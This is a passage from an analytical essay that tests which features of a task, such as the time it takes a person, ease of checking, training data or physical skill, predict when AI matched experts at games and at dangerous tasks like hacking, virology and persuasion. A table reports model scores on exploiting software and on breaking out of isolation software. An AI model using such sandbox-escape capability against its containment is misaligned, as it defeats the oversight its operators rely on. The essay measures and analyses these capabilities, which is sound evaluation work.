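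Google DeepMind's warnings came in a different order. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro said the model had reached an alert level that Google sets below its actual threshold for help with hacking. In August 2025, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reported a similar alert for biological and other weapons. OpenAI has no comparable date for persuasion, which it dropped in April 2025 from the categories its policy tracks.

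The order of biology and hacking in OpenAI's ratings also depends on the level. Biology reached High seven months before hacking, but hacking reached Critical first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model fell short on all four tests the company now uses for Critical biological capability. In biology, the High level is about helping a novice with a known pathogen, and the Critical level is about helping an expert with a new one.

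### The 2017 checklist

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, made an early attempt to say which tasks suit AI. In *What can machine learning do?* (2017), they proposed eight criteria:

- The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
- Large sets of examples exist, or someone can create them.
- Goals are clear, and so is the feedback.
- It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on wide background knowledge or common sense.
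- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the result.
- Some errors are acceptable.
- What the program has to learn does not change quickly.
- It needs no specialised dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The checklist deserves some credit because it was written before the events it can be tested against. Most of the items still seem sensible, and the last one correctly singles out laboratory work. The fourth has been the least accurate. It implied that AI would be slow to master virology exams, hacking and AI research, but AI has since matched experts at parts of all three.

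Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were describing programs that learn from labelled examples. They made an exception for chess and Go because a computer can simulate those games perfectly and generate its own examples. They did not foresee that training on general text would supply so much of the background knowledge.

The checklist also doesn't weight its items, so it can't rank two tasks that each fail a different one. More recent proposals mostly focus on one feature.

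### How long the task takes a person

METR measures AI progress by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs, however fast the model works. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR researchers timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results:

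chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that models' 80% horizons were about a fifth of their 50% horizons, which makes k about 0.86.

METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks by early 2026. If 12 hours is its 50% horizon and the curve has the same shape, the model would complete 80% of 2.4-hour tasks and about 23% of 48-hour tasks.

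A time horizon measured on one kind of work does not carry over to others. METR compared several domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found horizons that differed by more than a factor of 100. Models did far worse at operating a computer through its screen than at programming tasks of the same length.

METR also rates how messy its software tasks are, giving one point for each of 16 features that real work often has and tests often lack. Examples are mistakes that cannot be undone, a situation that changes during the task, and opponents who exploit weak play. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half. No task scored above 8, while METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The similar rates are therefore only weak evidence about progress on very messy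 tasks.

The table compares task length with the dates from the last two sections. It omits forecasting because there is no reliable figure for how long the professionals spent on each question.

| Task | Time for a person | When AI matched experts |
|---|---|---|
| Short AI research problems | 2 hours | 2024 |
| A virology exam question | 15–30 minutes | April 2025 |
| A persuasive text conversation | 14 minutes | About November 2025 |
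| The longest self-contained hacking tasks | 8–12 hours | Spring 2026 |
| AI experiments with a clear score | Up to 40 hours | About September 2026 |
| Laboratory work in virology | Weeks | Not yet shown |

In 12 of the 15 possible pairs among the six tasks, AI matched experts at the shorter task first. A random order would do at least that well about 7% of the time (49 of the 720 possible orders).

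This agreement is probably weaker than it looks. Test designers write longer tasks once models complete the short ones, so longer tasks would have later dates even if length had nothing to do with difficulty. Some of the task lengths are also time limits the designers set rather than the time an expert needs.

The time a task takes people predicts the order much less well for games. A serious game of chess takes hours and a hand of poker usually takes a minute or two, but AI overtook people at chess first. Since the 1940s, computers have also been able to do arithmetic in seconds that would take a person days. Human time is a guide to how hard a task is for AI only if the same things make it hard for both.

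### How easily someone can check an attempt

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to this law, the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good answer is, checking is fast, many answers can be checked at once, the result is reliable, and the score shows which of two answers is better rather than only marking them right or wrong.

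Karpathy similarly argues that ordinary software automates what programmers can specify, while trained models automate what someone can verify. Neither Wei nor Karpathy offers a numerical scale, so ranking tasks by verifiability takes judgement.

On a plain reading, AI should overtake humans early at hacking and AI experiments with a clear score, and late at forecasting, persuasion and laboratory work. Comparisons within a single field support this. In AI research, AI matched experts at experiments with a clear score before it could judge which research was worth doing. In virology, it matched them on questions with an answer key before laboratory work. Jaffe and Sherburn's test with hidden scoring also supports this, though not conclusively.

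The law predicts the order less well across fields. AI outperformed expert persuaders months before it completed the longest hacking tasks. A defender could reply that a listener's opinion straight after a conversation is quick to record, and that only lasting persuasion is hard to check. This distinction is reasonable and fits the results, but it is easier to draw after seeing them.

Chess is the clearest problem for the law. Checkmate has always been easy to recognise, yet 47 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Ing's million-dollar prize for Go expired unclaimed, although anyone could have checked a winning program. The law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so these delays don't contradict it. But it can't be used to predict a date, because nobody knows in advance when the available methods and computing power will make a task possible.

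Verifiability probably predicts the order better now than it did in 1990, because companies have a general method for using automatic checks to improve models. But they still have to choose which checks to use, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol was so weak at Connect Four.

### How much training data exists

Training data can be measured simply by counting tokens of text or, for a program such as AlphaStar, recorded games. In 2024, Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. One person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 90,000 years to read that much. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has used a similar calculation to describe a "100,000-year data gap" between language models and robots, because no comparable store of recorded physical movements exists.

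The availability of training data therefore predicts that AI will match experts at work done in text and code before it matches them in a laboratory, which agrees with the evidence so far. It also fits the order of StarCraft and Stratego, since AlphaStar had human games to imitate and DeepNash did not.

The amount of training data gives little help in ordering hacking, AI research, virology exams and persuasion, because all four have plenty of relevant text. Companies rarely publish what their models trained on, and a raw count gives a page of gossip the same weight as a page of a virology textbook. A count also leaves out data that programs generate themselves. AlphaZero used no human games, and GPT-6 Astra reached human level on the secret puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, for which there were no examples to copy.

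### Physical skill and slow feedback

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was easier to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that we see and move well, without noticing the effort, because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent.

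Moravec gave no scale either. Two rough measures are whether a task needs hands and how long each attempt takes to produce a result. Both place laboratory virology late in the order, and novices doing that work got no detectable benefit from AI in 2025. Moravec's idea doesn't predict the order among games, because a person can move the pieces for the program.

The two measures give different results for forecasting, which needs no physical skill but may leave a forecaster waiting months to learn the answer. AI still caught up with professional forecasters in 2026, perhaps because language models could learn from an enormous written record of past events. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a similar case. Each known shape had come from slow laboratory work, but a public database already held about 170,000 of them. Slow feedback seems to matter less when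 people have already collected many results.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra help separate the effect of physical skill from that of slow feedback, because the biology tests in the table run entirely on a computer. In each one, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | None given |
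| Breaking through isolation software | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | None given |
| Packaging of an engineered virus | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Hacking improved greatly between the two models, while two of the three biology scores hardly changed. The likely reason is that a model can practise on copies of software but not on new virus experiments. The models' inability to do physical work cannot explain the difference. However, the scores use different scales, and OpenAI calls its approach to the biology thresholds preliminary. The company may also have put much more effort into code than into predicting experiments.

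### Driving as a check

Driving is a useful test of size as a predictor because it has few controls. If steering is divided into 100 positions and the pedals into 20 settings, a driver has 2,000 choices at any moment, compared with 10^26 for AlphaStar. Yet driving took decades to automate. In 1987, a van built by Ernst Dickmanns' team in Germany drove itself at 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway. In 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles in a 142-mile desert race organised by DARPA. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix until October 2020.

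The number of controls is therefore a poor predictor. Counting possible camera images instead makes driving far larger than any game, but that count depends on the camera. Task length and the amount of data are also poor predictors, since most trips take minutes and people have recorded driving on a huge scale. Physical skill and slow feedback predict the order better than any of these measures.

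Tolerance for error, another item on the 2017 checklist, also helps predict the order. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule used earlier for hacking attempts, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

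Crashes are easy to recognise, but the worst ones are so rare that using them to check a self-driving car's safety takes a very long time. Less serious crashes happen more often, so they can be used sooner. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles to January 2025.

This makes driving a misleading model for dangerous capabilities. A carmaker has to avoid almost every failure, but an attacker may need only one success in hundreds of attempts. If the need for reliability caused most of the delay in driving, we should not expect a similar delay in hacking.

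### Scoring the predictors

The table scores how well size, hidden information and the four rival predictors match both records. An asterisk marks a score that depends on choices made after the results were known.

| Predictor | Games | Dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fair*: larger games mostly came later | No score: no agreed size |
| Hidden information | Fair: Stratego came late, but poker came with Go | Poor*: persuasion came too early |
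| Time for a person | Poor: chess came before poker | Fair*: right for 12 of 15 pairs |
| Ease of checking | No score: every game has a clear result | Mixed*: right within fields, less so across them |
| Training data | Mixed*: StarCraft fits, AlphaZero does not | Fair*: text came before laboratory work |
| Physical skill and slow feedback | No score: a program needs no body | Fair: laboratory work is late, but forecasting was not |

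Size has an asterisk for games because the number of positions fits the dates better than tree size does, and nobody had a strong reason to prefer that measure beforehand. Ranking tasks by hidden information correctly puts virology exams before persuasion. It also wrongly puts AI experiments before persuasion, since a listener's beliefs are hidden and an experimenter has no opponent. Hidden information has an asterisk because there is no count of how much information is hidden in each task.

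The result for the time a person needs depends most on which tasks are chosen. The result for ease of checking depends most on whether persuasion counts as easy to check, and the data scores depend on which records count as relevant. Moravec's idea doesn't depend on a similar judgment, since it dates from 1988 and laboratory work is plainly physical, but a single late task is very little support for it.

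### How many independent cases are there?

The six tasks used to test length come from only four fields. Counting each field once, with the exam representing virology and the 40-hour experiments representing AI research, leaves four tasks and so six pairs to compare. Length correctly orders five of the six pairs, but a random order would do at least that well one time in six.

Even those four are not independent, because language models from a few companies produced all the results, and a better model tends to improve at several tasks together. The dates may depend more on when language models became good in general than on differences between the tasks. The games are somewhat more independent, because separate teams built many of the programs, but their dates fall into two clusters that probably reflect two generations of methods.

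Trying several predictors makes it more likely that one will match by chance. If six unrelated predictors each had a one-in-15 chance of fitting as well as length does, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them did. The true chance could be higher, because each predictor can be measured in several ways.

Experiments that change only one feature avoid much of this problem. Jones did so for size in Hex, and Jaffe and Sherburn did so for clear scoring in AI research. Similar experiments could vary the amount of relevant training data, or how long a model waits for feedback, and measure how much each affects how quickly the model improves at the same task.
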